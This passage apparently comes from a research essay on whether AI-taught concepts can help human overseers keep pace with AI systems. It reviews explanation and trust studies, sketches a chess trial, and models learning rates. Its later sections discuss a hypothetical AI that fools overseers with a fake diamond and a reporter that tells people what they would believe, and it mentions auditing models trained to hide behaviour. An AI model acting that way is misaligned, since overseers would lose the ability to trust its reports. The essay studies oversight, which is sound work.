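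AI teaching could be more concentrated than national curricula and standard textbooks, because teachers interpret those differently and students can usually find someone who disagrees. Yakura and colleagues note that many people talk to just a few AI systems, which is closer to early broadcasting than to conversation between equals. In their simulation of a social network, one well-connected source that always used the same word changed the population's language much more than an equally persistent speaker in a random position, and it influenced even people who never had contact with it.

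Students also rarely have to check their human teachers later. Accountants, for example, don't normally learn what counts as a loss from the company whose books they will audit. An overseer who learns from the AI system under review is like an auditor trained by that company, and the same would be true if the teacher under review were human. A separate AI tutor would help, provided that it did not simply repeat the system's own account of its concepts.

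People can also check whether a concept is useful without trusting whoever taught it, by testing whether it predicts an outcome they care about. For example, the pathologists' scores for the tumour feature could be compared with patients' survival. The choice of outcome matters because the hospital system's concept of "reversible" would correctly predict what the dashboard shows, but the backups would still be at risk.

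### Safeguards

AI tutors may not be very independent of one another, which would weaken the safeguard of learning from several. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examined 105 language models for conformity in their answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traced similarities in models' outputs to their base models, the versions that exist before developers train them to act as assistants. Tutors from three companies could therefore share a fault. In the hospital example, they would probably all miss the backups if they had learned from the same dashboard data. A tutor that had learned from records of failed restorations, or an engineer who had once had to rebuild a system from backups, would be more useful than several more tutors that had learned from the dashboard.

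Researchers can also compare a lesson with the model's internals, for instance by scoring the tutor's examples with the concept vector. The comparison could expose a tutor that teaches one concept while the system uses another, but it would not help the hospital, because its system taught the concept it used. The check also depends on people interpreting the internals correctly. If they rely on the model to explain its internals, the circularity returns.

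Testing outcomes that the teacher did not choose would help the hospital much more. Suppose engineers pick 50 of the 188 approved changes at random, apply each one to a copy of the hospital's systems, and then try to restore everything. They would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the eight harmful changes, and a single failure would show that something was wrong with the concept. The engineers might find no problem if the AI system chose the 50 changes or if they looked only at the dashboard. These tests are harder to run on plans that people can't safely try on a copy or at a small scale.

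The engineers would also have to think of checking the backups, which is a reason to keep older concepts in use. Some overseers could judge whether a change is reversible in the sense they used before the course, and record their answer before seeing the system's verdict. The hospital could then investigate the cases where the old and new concepts give different answers. The old concept will sometimes be wrong, so the hospital should settle these cases by testing the change.

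Old concepts are unlikely to survive without deliberate effort. Choi and colleagues found that the Go patterns that dominated before 2017 quickly became obsolete once players could consult a program. To preserve older concepts, an organization could keep one team that never takes the AI tutor's course and compare its results with those of the other teams. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the related proposal that selection between groups can protect against people substituting AI for their own work. Its evidence comes from simulated populations, and nobody has yet tested the idea with teams of overseers. A separate team would also be expensive, and if a concept was entirely new to people, the team would have no older version to preserve.

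Warnings take less effort, but the evidence that they work is mixed. They did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant, whereas *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from brief teaching about AI. An overseer who knows that a tutor may be biased still needs to find out which of the tutor's concepts are faulty. In the hospital, nobody would know from a general warning about AI that they should check the backups.

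## Testing whether taught concepts improve oversight

The hospital's overseers could get full marks on a test of the AI system's concept of "reversible" and still approve changes that would damage the backups. Such a test therefore can't show whether people who have learned a concept have become better at judging an AI system. Researchers have studied parts of that question, mostly by explaining a model's decisions to people in terms they already knew.

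### From learning a concept to catching a mistake

A lesson improves oversight only if the overseer can then recognize the concept in a new case, predict what the AI system will do, notice if that would be wrong, and prevent it. For example, a doctor who oversees a system that reads chest scans has just learned what a spiky edge means. The doctor sees a faint one on a new scan, expects the system to recommend a biopsy, realizes that an old infection explains the edge, and cancels the biopsy. The doctor could fail at any of these steps by missing the edge, misjudging how much weight the system gives it, assuming that the system must be right, or changing a setting that has no effect on the recommendation.

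Suppose that when the system makes a mistake, the doctor completes each of these four steps 80% of the time, if the earlier ones succeeded. The doctor then prevents 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the mistakes. A lesson that brought the first step to 100% would raise this to only 51%. People can sometimes skip the prediction because they see the system's decision before judging it, but they need to predict its behaviour when they decide which cases to trust it with.

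People may also pay too little attention to learn anything. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every AI explanation in detail, contrary to its initial assumption.

### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts two ways to test it, which Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to oversight, because overseers need to know how a system will behave in cases nobody has explained to them.

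Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When the follow-up reversed one of the original question's assumptions, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

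Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up. They could mislead when they contained a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

People did much better in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), where they watched an agent and predicted its next action. The agent might have been following a pattern they knew nothing about. With the best explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high as with no explanation or with simpler ones. A language model wrote these explanations, and they worked about as well as those by human experts. It is probably easier to use a pattern in an agent's behaviour to predict its next action than to apply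 a justification of one answer to a different question.

Participants in both studies made their predictions just after reading an explanation of the same case, so the results don't show how well they could predict later without one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter test. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with an image classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. Tests of overseers should also use new cases without explanations.

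To save money, researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants, as *ConSim* (2025) does to evaluate concept-based explanations. Hong and Roth's results are a reason not to rely on these stand-ins. Explanations improved the accuracy of their two stand-in models by about 15 and 31 percentage points, compared with 2 points for people, though the models were tested on a wider set of questions. On the questions that people answered, a stand-in's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are meant to test.

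### Trust and accuracy

Explanations can make people trust a model more without making them better at judging it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, even incorrect ones.

Later medical studies explained AI diagnoses in the terms specialists use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later also saw the features behind it, such as grey patterns, marked on the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study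 with 76 dermatologists.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied concept bottleneck models, which estimate whether each of a set of human concepts is present and then use those estimates to make a decision. People can inspect and change the estimates. In one experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Some used a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time, and others used one that did so 81.3% of the time.

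| Study | Accuracy with AI but no explanations | Accuracy with AI and explanations | Trust or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues (2024), clinicians | 72.3% | 73.2% | Trust up 18%, confidence up 12% |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025), dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | Agreement up from 85.5% to 87.4% (in 753 eye-tracked cases); trust not measured |
| Furby and colleagues, better blackjack model | 84.6% | 91.0% | Agreement up from 79.8% to 84.5% |
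| Furby and colleagues, worse blackjack model | 78.1% | 81.4% | Agreement up from 70.4% to 73.9% |

In the 2024 study, the gains in trust and confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not (p = 0.34). The AI system's diagnosis alone had already raised accuracy by about 6 points. Clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch the system's mistakes.

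The 2025 study found a significant gain of 2.8 points, or less than half an image out of the 16 each dermatologist diagnosed. The system showed only its highest-confidence explanation, which may have been easier to use than the full list in the earlier study. But the dermatologists diagnosed the same images twice, always with explanations the second time, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because doctors have a limited ability to recognize medical images they have seen before.

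The blackjack players also chose better moves with explanations, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement). Without AI, people chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Both models played better than that, so anyone who followed the advice more often would have improved without learning to spot bad advice. Researchers would need a separate score for the moves where the model was wrong to find out whether explanations helped people notice mistakes.

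Furby and colleagues also had 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnose 10 images each. The doctors were 78.3% accurate, but all 12 had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved their accuracy. The doctors changed at least one of the model's concepts in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of those cases and in 82% of the others. The model was right on 7 of the 10 images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy.

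However, the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the model. A doctor can also agree with the model at the right rate but on the wrong diagnoses. For example, a doctor who accepted all three of the model's mistakes and rejected three of its seven correct diagnoses would agree with it 70% of the time but get only 4 of the 10 images right.

Even when an explanation exposes a fault, people may not recognize it as one. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether someone near railway tracks was in danger. With each decision, participants saw five other images that the AI treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much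 similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

Participants rated the AI's performance at 55.0 out of 100 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Only 5 of the 59 participants gave clearly lower ratings when the background stayed the same, while 14 gave clearly higher ones. This is worrying, but the rating was an imperfect test because it measured how well participants thought the AI had done its job, and an AI that relies on the background can still be right about a given image. Asking participants whether the AI would recognize the same danger at another station would have been a more direct test.

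### Finding and repairing a flaw

Interpretability tools may help specialists find faults, but the studies with human participants are small. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) tested one tool with eight machine learning researchers and engineers. The tool shows which internal features contributed most to an image model's decision and lets the user turn each one up or down. The study used two flaws its designers already knew about. Written words in an image could override what the image showed, and replacing a man with a woman could push the model towards a lower-status job. Seven participants identified the first flaw and all eight identified the second.

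All eight also corrected the model's decisions, including some who had not worked out what was wrong. They could see the correct label for each image, so they could turn features down until the model gave the right answer. The study had no group without the tool, and nearly everyone succeeded, so it doesn't show how much the tool helped. Participants also warned that a correction to one image might not work on others. Still, the study tested something closer to oversight than many studies of such tools do. For example, *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool for exploring concepts in language models, but its 12-person study focused on usability, according to Labarta and colleagues.

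Even when an overseer notices a fault, their response may have no effect. The 12 doctors in Furby and colleagues' experiment made 93 changes to the model's concepts, but only 14 changed its diagnosis. A correct response can even make a model worse. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark irrelevant concepts in models that told waterbirds from landbirds. The models relied partly on the background, so they treated "beach" and "lake" as evidence of a waterbird.

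The benefit of finding the flaw depended heavily on how Enouen and Galhotra repaired it. When they removed the marked concepts, accuracy on the group of images each model handled worst rose from 71.9% to 74.4% for one model but fell from 25.8% to 13.9% for the other, which had far fewer concepts left to use. When they used the same feedback to retrain the models with a method designed to break the link between birds and backgrounds, accuracy rose to 79.4% and 51.9%.

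When researchers plant flaws themselves, they know what there is to find and can score results against it. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to hide some behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this method with AI agents as the auditors, so it measures how much a tool helps an AI system, not a person. It also cautions that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help find those that arise naturally.

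### A trial of the whole chain

A chess trial could test whether teaching people a machine-unique concept helps them catch a program's mistakes. Researchers would extract a concept as Schut and colleagues did, then make a flawed copy of the program that doesn't use it, perhaps by removing the concept vector's contribution to the activations. Participants would approve or reject each move the copy proposes. To avoid relying on the program that supplied the concept, the researchers would play out each position with other strong programs and keep only the positions with a clear result.

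Chance would decide which of four groups each participant joined, and all groups would study for the same number of hours:

| Group | What people study | What comparing it with the concept group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor and concept | An AI tutor teaches the machine-unique concept | – |
| Tutor alone | The same tutor teaches familiar chess ideas | Whether the new concept adds anything to good tutoring |
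| Practice alone | The same positions and results, with no tutor or concept | Whether people could learn as much from the positions themselves |
| Misleading lesson | The same tutor teaches a false concept just as convincingly | Whether it matters that the concept is true |

The misleading lesson matters because a lesson can persuade people for reasons unrelated to its content. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested 83 people in three groups, which saw explanations of a biased model with different amounts of extra material. As its title indicates, such material can lead people to support a model that doesn't deserve it. If people who had learned a false chess concept caught as many bad moves as those who had learned the true one, the gain would probably have come from looking harder in general. The researchers would have to correct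 the false lesson after the last test.

Everyone would take a test without AI right after the lesson and another a month later. Both would include transfer positions, such as endgames if the lesson had used only middlegame positions. Participants would approve or reject moves first, because questions about the concept could give them a hint. They would then suggest better moves, predict what the program would do in new positions, and sort positions by whether the concept applied. If the concept group sorted positions well but still approved bad moves, this would show that the lesson had worked and the later steps had failed.

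The score has to count false alarms, since someone who rejects every move will catch every flaw. Suppose the test has 20 bad moves and 20 good ones. One player rejects 15 bad moves and 10 good ones, and another rejects 12 bad moves and 2 good ones. Subtracting the share of good moves rejected from the share of bad moves rejected gives the first player 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 and the second 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The second player is the better overseer despite catching fewer flaws. The test should also include bad moves unrelated to the concept, to check for the general change of approach that the grandmaster study could not rule out.

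The researchers should set the correct answers and scoring rules in advance. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did this, although its auditor was a language model. Its researchers recorded their judging rules before training any of the medical models to be tested, then sealed a list of the flaws they had planted. The auditor found a reversed effect of age on the predicted risk of death in all three attempts on one model, but missed a subtler reversal in another model all three times. A trial with people should also include flaws of different sizes, or everyone might catch all of them or none.

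### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the practice group catches 25% of the bad moves and the concept group catches 46%, a difference about as large as the four grandmasters' gain. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive. The standard formula for the number of independent answers needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

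The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.46, n is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2484) / 0.0441, or about 78. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 81, so each group needs about 80 answers.

If four players each judged 20 bad moves, their 80 answers would not be independent, because a strong player tends to get many of them right. If each person gives m answers, the total number needed must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With 20 answers each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs 232 answers, or 12 people, making 48 in the whole trial. If ρ is 0.2, the trial needs 80 people. Longer tests reduce the number of people needed, but with a ρ of 0.2 each group still needs at least 16.

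The analysis also has to account for each person giving multiple answers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 7,455 answers from 693 people, about 11 each, and analyzed them with a mixed-effects model, which is standard for such data.

Comparing the concept group with the tutor-only group would probably require many more people, because good tutoring in familiar ideas may help too. If the tutor-only group caught 35% of the bad moves, detecting the difference between 35% and 46% would require about 310 independent answers per group. With 20 answers per person and a ρ of 0.1, that means 45 people per group and 180 in all. A stricter significance threshold to account for three comparisons with the concept group would raise the total to about 240, not including extra people to make up for those who miss the delayed test.

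Few studies of experts come close to this size. Schut and colleagues had 4 grandmasters, Labarta and colleagues had 8 practitioners, and Furby and colleagues had 12 doctors. The two larger melanoma studies had 116 and 76 participants, which shows that researchers can recruit more specialists when a profession is big enough. The 2025 study offered its participants credit as collaborators instead of payment. Researchers could not find 180 chess players as strong as the four grandmasters, so a chess trial would have to use weaker players, and a small pilot would first have to check that they can learn the concept.

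Researchers could halve the trial to about 90 people by keeping only the tutor-and-concept and tutor-alone groups. But without the misleading lesson, they could not tell whether people caught more bad moves because the concept was true or because an unfamiliar idea made them more suspicious of the program.

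## Whether human learning can keep pace with AI

A lesson that improves oversight is of little use if the AI system has changed by the time people finish learning it. Researchers have measured in detail how fast students learn small skills by practising with software. But nobody has measured how many new concepts overseers need each year or how quickly that number is growing, so any comparison of how fast people learn with how fast they need to learn rests partly on assumptions.

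### How much practice a small skill takes

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, from late elementary school to college, who used tutoring software, educational games or online courses. It divided each course into knowledge components, which are small skills that students can practise separately. For example, knowing to multiply first in 30 − 2 × 8 is one component, and subtracting is another.

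They measured performance in log-odds. If p is the chance of a correct answer, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and an 80% chance has log-odds of 1.39. On this scale they fitted a straight line:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The starting level and the learning rate are each the sum of an average for the whole dataset, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the component. A version of the model that used the calendar time since a student first met a component, instead of the number of attempts, predicted answers best in only 1 of 20 datasets. Students seem to improve by practicing the particular skill, not because time passes.

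Across 27 datasets, the median starting level was about 65% correct, usually after a lecture or some reading. The median learning rate was 0.09 per attempt, which adds about 2 percentage points at that level. Koedinger and colleagues count 80% as mastery. A student with both median values would need

(ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.65 / 0.35)) / 0.09 = (1.386 − 0.619) / 0.09 ≈ 8.5 attempts

They report 7.24 attempts because they made this calculation for each of the 27 datasets and took the median of the results, which can differ from the result for the median values. For example, if students in three courses have to gain 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in log-odds, at rates of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.20 per attempt, they need 5, 10 and 5 attempts. The median is 5, but the median distance divided by the median rate is 0.8 / 0.12, or 6.7. The mean of the 27 results was 12.27, so students in some courses needed many more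 than 8.5 attempts.

Overseers would probably have to do better than 80%. At the same rate, going from 65% to 95% takes about 26 attempts. People might start at 50% on a yes-or-no question about a concept that nobody can explain well, and they would then need about 33 attempts to reach 95%.

Even these figures may be too low, because people tend to gain less from each attempt as they practise. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) followed Chinese school students practising musical pitches. They were right 65.6% of the time on their first attempt at a pitch, 70.4% on their fifth and 72.7% on their thirtieth. In log-odds, they gained about 0.055 per attempt up to the fifth and less than 0.005 per attempt after that. If they had kept improving at the rate of the first five attempts, they would have passed 80% well before the thirtieth.

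### How much learners differ

Students who started in the lower half typically got 55% correct at first and needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while those in the upper half started at 75% and needed about 4. Learning rates varied much less, with a typical slower learner needing about 8 attempts and a typical faster one about 7. Koedinger and colleagues conclude that, with good practice material and enough effort, "anyone can learn anything they want". If so, an organization could choose its overseers mainly for what they already know. It should also expect some concepts to take much longer than others, because learning rates varied about seven times as much between the components being learned as between students.

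The similarity between students may come partly from how the researchers used the data. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result, but also found that a few very long runs of practice had a large influence. In one dataset, the 16% of runs that went beyond ten attempts supplied 80% of the answers.

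When the researchers kept only the first ten attempts at each component, the estimated spread in students' learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets they could compare. The spread in starting levels hardly changed. The median learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126, which would reduce the 8.5 attempts to about 6 if the starting level stayed the same. In all nine datasets where they could fit short and long runs separately, learning rates varied more in the short runs.

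This could be because learning curves flatten with practice. A straight line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to a hundred, and after enough practice everyone's line is nearly flat, so students appear to learn at similar speeds. Tutoring software also often moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so the length of a run of attempts depends on how well the student is doing. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that students learn at very different speeds, since their shorter runs are not a more accurate measure of learning speed. But the claim that students learn at similar speeds is now much less certain than the claim that they start from different levels.

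A larger replication used the same model, so it does not settle the matter. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) studied over 15,000 students on six mathematics topics and again found that students' learning rates differed little. The average rates were much higher than 0.09, ranging from 0.16 to 0.48 per attempt. Given each topic's starting level, a typical student would need between zero and about eight attempts to reach 80%.

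The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the model leaves out how much students learn from the first explanation. Suppose one student understands it almost at once and starts at 75%, while another half understands it and starts at 55%. The first student needs 3 or 4 attempts to reach 80% and the second needs 13, but the model gives them the same learning rate because both gain about 0.08 or 0.09 in log-odds per attempt.

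Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting level to earlier experience, but their data can't rule out that some students learn more from an explanation. Skycak's evidence that they do is mostly personal. One gifted pupil got top marks in a calculus exam after about 400 problems, while a class of five who had each done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. That is too few people to show how common such differences are. The objection still matters for overseers whatever causes the difference, because an employer has to pay for all the time it takes to learn a concept, including the explanation.

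Most concepts that overseers need are also larger than a knowledge component. If a concept has 30 components and each takes 8.5 four-minute attempts to learn, practice takes 17 hours. Adding 3 hours of explanation brings the total to 20 hours. This is only a rough guess, since nobody has measured how long it takes to learn a concept that people did not already have. Experts may need far less time, as the grandmasters had only four examples to learn each AlphaZero concept from.

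### A simple model of the race

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose overseers need R0 new concepts a year at the start, and this number grows exponentially at a rate g. After t years they need R0·e^(gt) new concepts a year. If the number doubles every year, g is ln(2), or about 0.69.

A team of n people, each with h hours a year to study, has nh hours in total. If a concept takes τ hours to learn and no two people learn the same one, the team can learn nh/τ concepts a year. It begins to fall behind at a time T, when need equals capacity:

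R0·e^(gT) = nh/τ, so T = ln(nh / (τR0)) / g

For example, ten people who each study for 200 hours a year, at 20 hours per concept, can together learn 100 concepts a year. If they need 25 a year now and the number doubles annually, they will need 100 in two years and fall behind after that.

Now suppose that better teaching lets them learn k times faster, so that each concept takes τ/k hours. Their capacity rises to knh/τ, and the new time is

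ln(knh / (τR0)) / g = T + ln(k)/g

Learning k times as fast therefore delays the shortfall by ln(k)/g years, whatever the size of the team. If need doubles every year, learning twice as fast delays it by one year, because ln(2)/ln(2) = 1. The table shows the delay for other values.

| How much faster people learn | Need doubles every 6 months | Need doubles every year | Need doubles every 3 years |
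|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |

The Navy's Digital Tutor trained technicians in 16 weeks instead of 35. If the amount of learning needed for oversight doubled every year, a speedup of that size would offset about 1.1 years of growth. Hiring twice as many overseers would offset as much growth as teaching them twice as fast. Cheap AI tutoring can help train the extra overseers even if it doesn't save study time, although the employer still has to pay them.

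When a team falls behind, its ability to check the system declines gradually. If the number of new concepts doubles each year, the team can learn half of them one year after the shortfall begins, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. It keeps the concepts it learned before, which may cover many routine decisions.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that need grows exponentially. If the team's need rose by 25 concepts each year instead of doubling, it would reach 100 after three years and 200 after seven. Learning twice as fast would then give the team four more years. If need stayed at 25 a year, the team would not fall behind.

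### Specialists and relevant concepts

The team of ten can learn 100 concepts a year only if its members specialize. If everyone had to learn every concept, the team could cover just 10 a year and would already be behind. An organization might want two people to know each concept so that they can check each other. The team could then cover 50 a year and would fall behind after one year instead of two. In general, requiring m people to know each concept makes the team fall behind ln(m)/g years sooner.

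Specialists have trouble when a decision depends on several concepts at once. If each of the ten people knows a different tenth of the concepts, and a plan depends on three concepts picked at random, the chance that one of them knows all three is only about 1%. They would have to consult one another on nearly every such plan, and might still miss a danger that comes from how the concepts interact.

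People need to learn only the concepts that affect the decisions they check, not everything a system represents. If only one in ten new concepts affects those decisions, the team initially needs to learn 2.5 a year instead of 25. If the number needed doubles annually, this delays the shortfall by 3.3 years.

The benefit is much larger if the number of relevant concepts also grows more slowly. An AI system that maintains a hospital's computers might find many new ways to organize repairs, while its overseers still mainly need to know whether each change is reversible and what it could damage. If the team needed to learn 25 concepts a year at first, and that number doubled every three years instead of every year, the team would keep up for six years instead of two. Learning twice as fast would then gain another three years.

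However, somebody has to decide which concepts are relevant, possibly before people understand them. The harm from leaving out an important one could outweigh the benefit of the saved study time. An organization could start with past failures and near misses, then teach the concepts that would have helped people catch them. But this would not identify concepts needed only for kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

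### Prerequisites and forgetting

Prerequisites limit how much a larger team can help. If each new concept builds on the one before, a person has to learn them in order. At 200 hours a year and 20 hours per concept, each person can learn at most ten of these concepts a year, however many colleagues they have. So a team could have plenty of total study time and still fail to follow a system whose newest concepts are 30 steps beyond what people know.

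Some evidence suggests that weak preparation mostly adds work at the beginning instead of slowing every later lesson. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) analysed more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry lessons at two-year colleges. Students' starting levels varied strongly on topics that used a lot of mathematics, but their learning rates were almost unrelated to their preparation in mathematics. However, these students already knew enough to take the course, and estimates of learning rates may depend on which attempts researchers include, as Lee and colleagues found.

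Forgetting can stop a team from growing its vocabulary even if the need for new concepts stays constant. Suppose a team has 2,000 study hours a year, and each concept it knows takes two hours of review a year. Once it knows 500 concepts, review takes up half its study time, and it can learn only 50 new concepts a year. At 1,000 concepts, it has no time left for new ones. In general, a team with nh study hours a year can maintain at most nh/r concepts, where r is the number of review hours each concept needs per year.

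Learning a concept more thoroughly might reduce the need for review. Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun (2022) found in data from the learning system ALEKS that a higher standard of mastery was initially associated with better retention. But a higher standard takes more practice, so it raises τ. An AI tutor could save time by reminding people of a concept just before they are likely to forget it. Teams could also stop reviewing concepts that only retired systems used, which would help most if new systems replaced old concepts instead of adding to them.

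### What AI's progress says about the need

The model's most important unknown is g, and measures of AI progress are a poor guide to it. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

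AI is clearly improving fast, but the index doesn't count new concepts, so its steady rise of 14 points a year could mean that the number people need to learn each year is constant or that it is growing. If every point brought the same number of new concepts, a team that could keep up now could keep up indefinitely. But if the number of new concepts a year doubled with every 14 points, the team would have to learn twice as many each year as the year before.

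Some of the rise may not involve new concepts, since a reasoning model can score higher by spending longer on ideas people already have. The faster progress of reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that people have more to learn, though these models may also discover new ideas while they reason.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had taken the overall lead with 166 points. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score does not mean that a model can do a whole job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

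Researchers could measure g more directly by extracting concepts from successive versions of one system and testing which concepts change the decisions people have to check. They would need to use the same extraction method and thresholds each time. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a larger dictionary of features, or a more lenient filter, for growth in the system's knowledge.

### Why machines may learn more cheaply

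People might hope that AI will help them learn as fast as machines do. Christiano and colleagues examine this hope with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake could produce the same video as a plan that stops a thief.

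A proposed second part, the reporter, would use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But the reporter might learn to give the answer a person would believe after watching the video, instead of the true one. The two answers are the same in every case that people understand, so training can't distinguish them.

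One way to distinguish them is to expand what people understand. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that people could label harder cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", their term for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world. They suggest that AI might speed up this process enough for human understanding to keep pace. To consider the best case, they assume that the assistants are safe and describe their findings honestly.

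They object that this may take too much computing. The predictor gets its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors, without anyone having to understand the adjustments. People doing science make changes they understand, and there is no reason to expect them to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They find it plausible that a model able to break down and explain why a protein folds as it does would take significantly more computing to train.

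Suppose training the predictor costs $10 million, and training assistants that can explain everything it has learned costs $100 million. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the cost of the original system, because they worry that developers will otherwise have a strong incentive to use the unsafe version. With an extra $1 million, the assistants could explain only part of what the predictor has learned. The reporter could then answer correctly whenever people could check, but fail to report tampering that relied on knowledge the assistants couldn't explain. For example, a plan might corrupt a computer's memory through a property of transistors that people have never understood.

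Christiano and colleagues hold solutions to a worst-case standard, so they reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. They fear that a method that works on systems of about human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They also think that simple worst cases are quicker to study than real systems. Their argument therefore shows that AI help could fail to close the gap, not that it usually will. They accept that either science or gradient descent could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge, and suggest that science might do better if the new knowledge were a deep change in physics.

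Christiano and colleagues also consider the reply that groups of people doing science might be able to learn anything gradient descent can. They agree that a good argument for this would undermine their objection, but they don't see how to make one.

A more promising reply is that people don't have to discover something to understand it. Once gradient descent has produced a good model of the world, people can inspect it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules, but given the code and a video of its output, they might match parts of the code to familiar things in a few years.

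Experience so far gives this reply some support. Computer scientists simplified AI proofs within days, and Go professionals improved for about two years after a strong program became available. Both groups used ideas that people had not found on their own. But the proofs used definitions that specialists already knew, and the Go players could improve without understanding the program's reasons. Neither case shows that people could quickly understand a large network whose concepts are unlike theirs.

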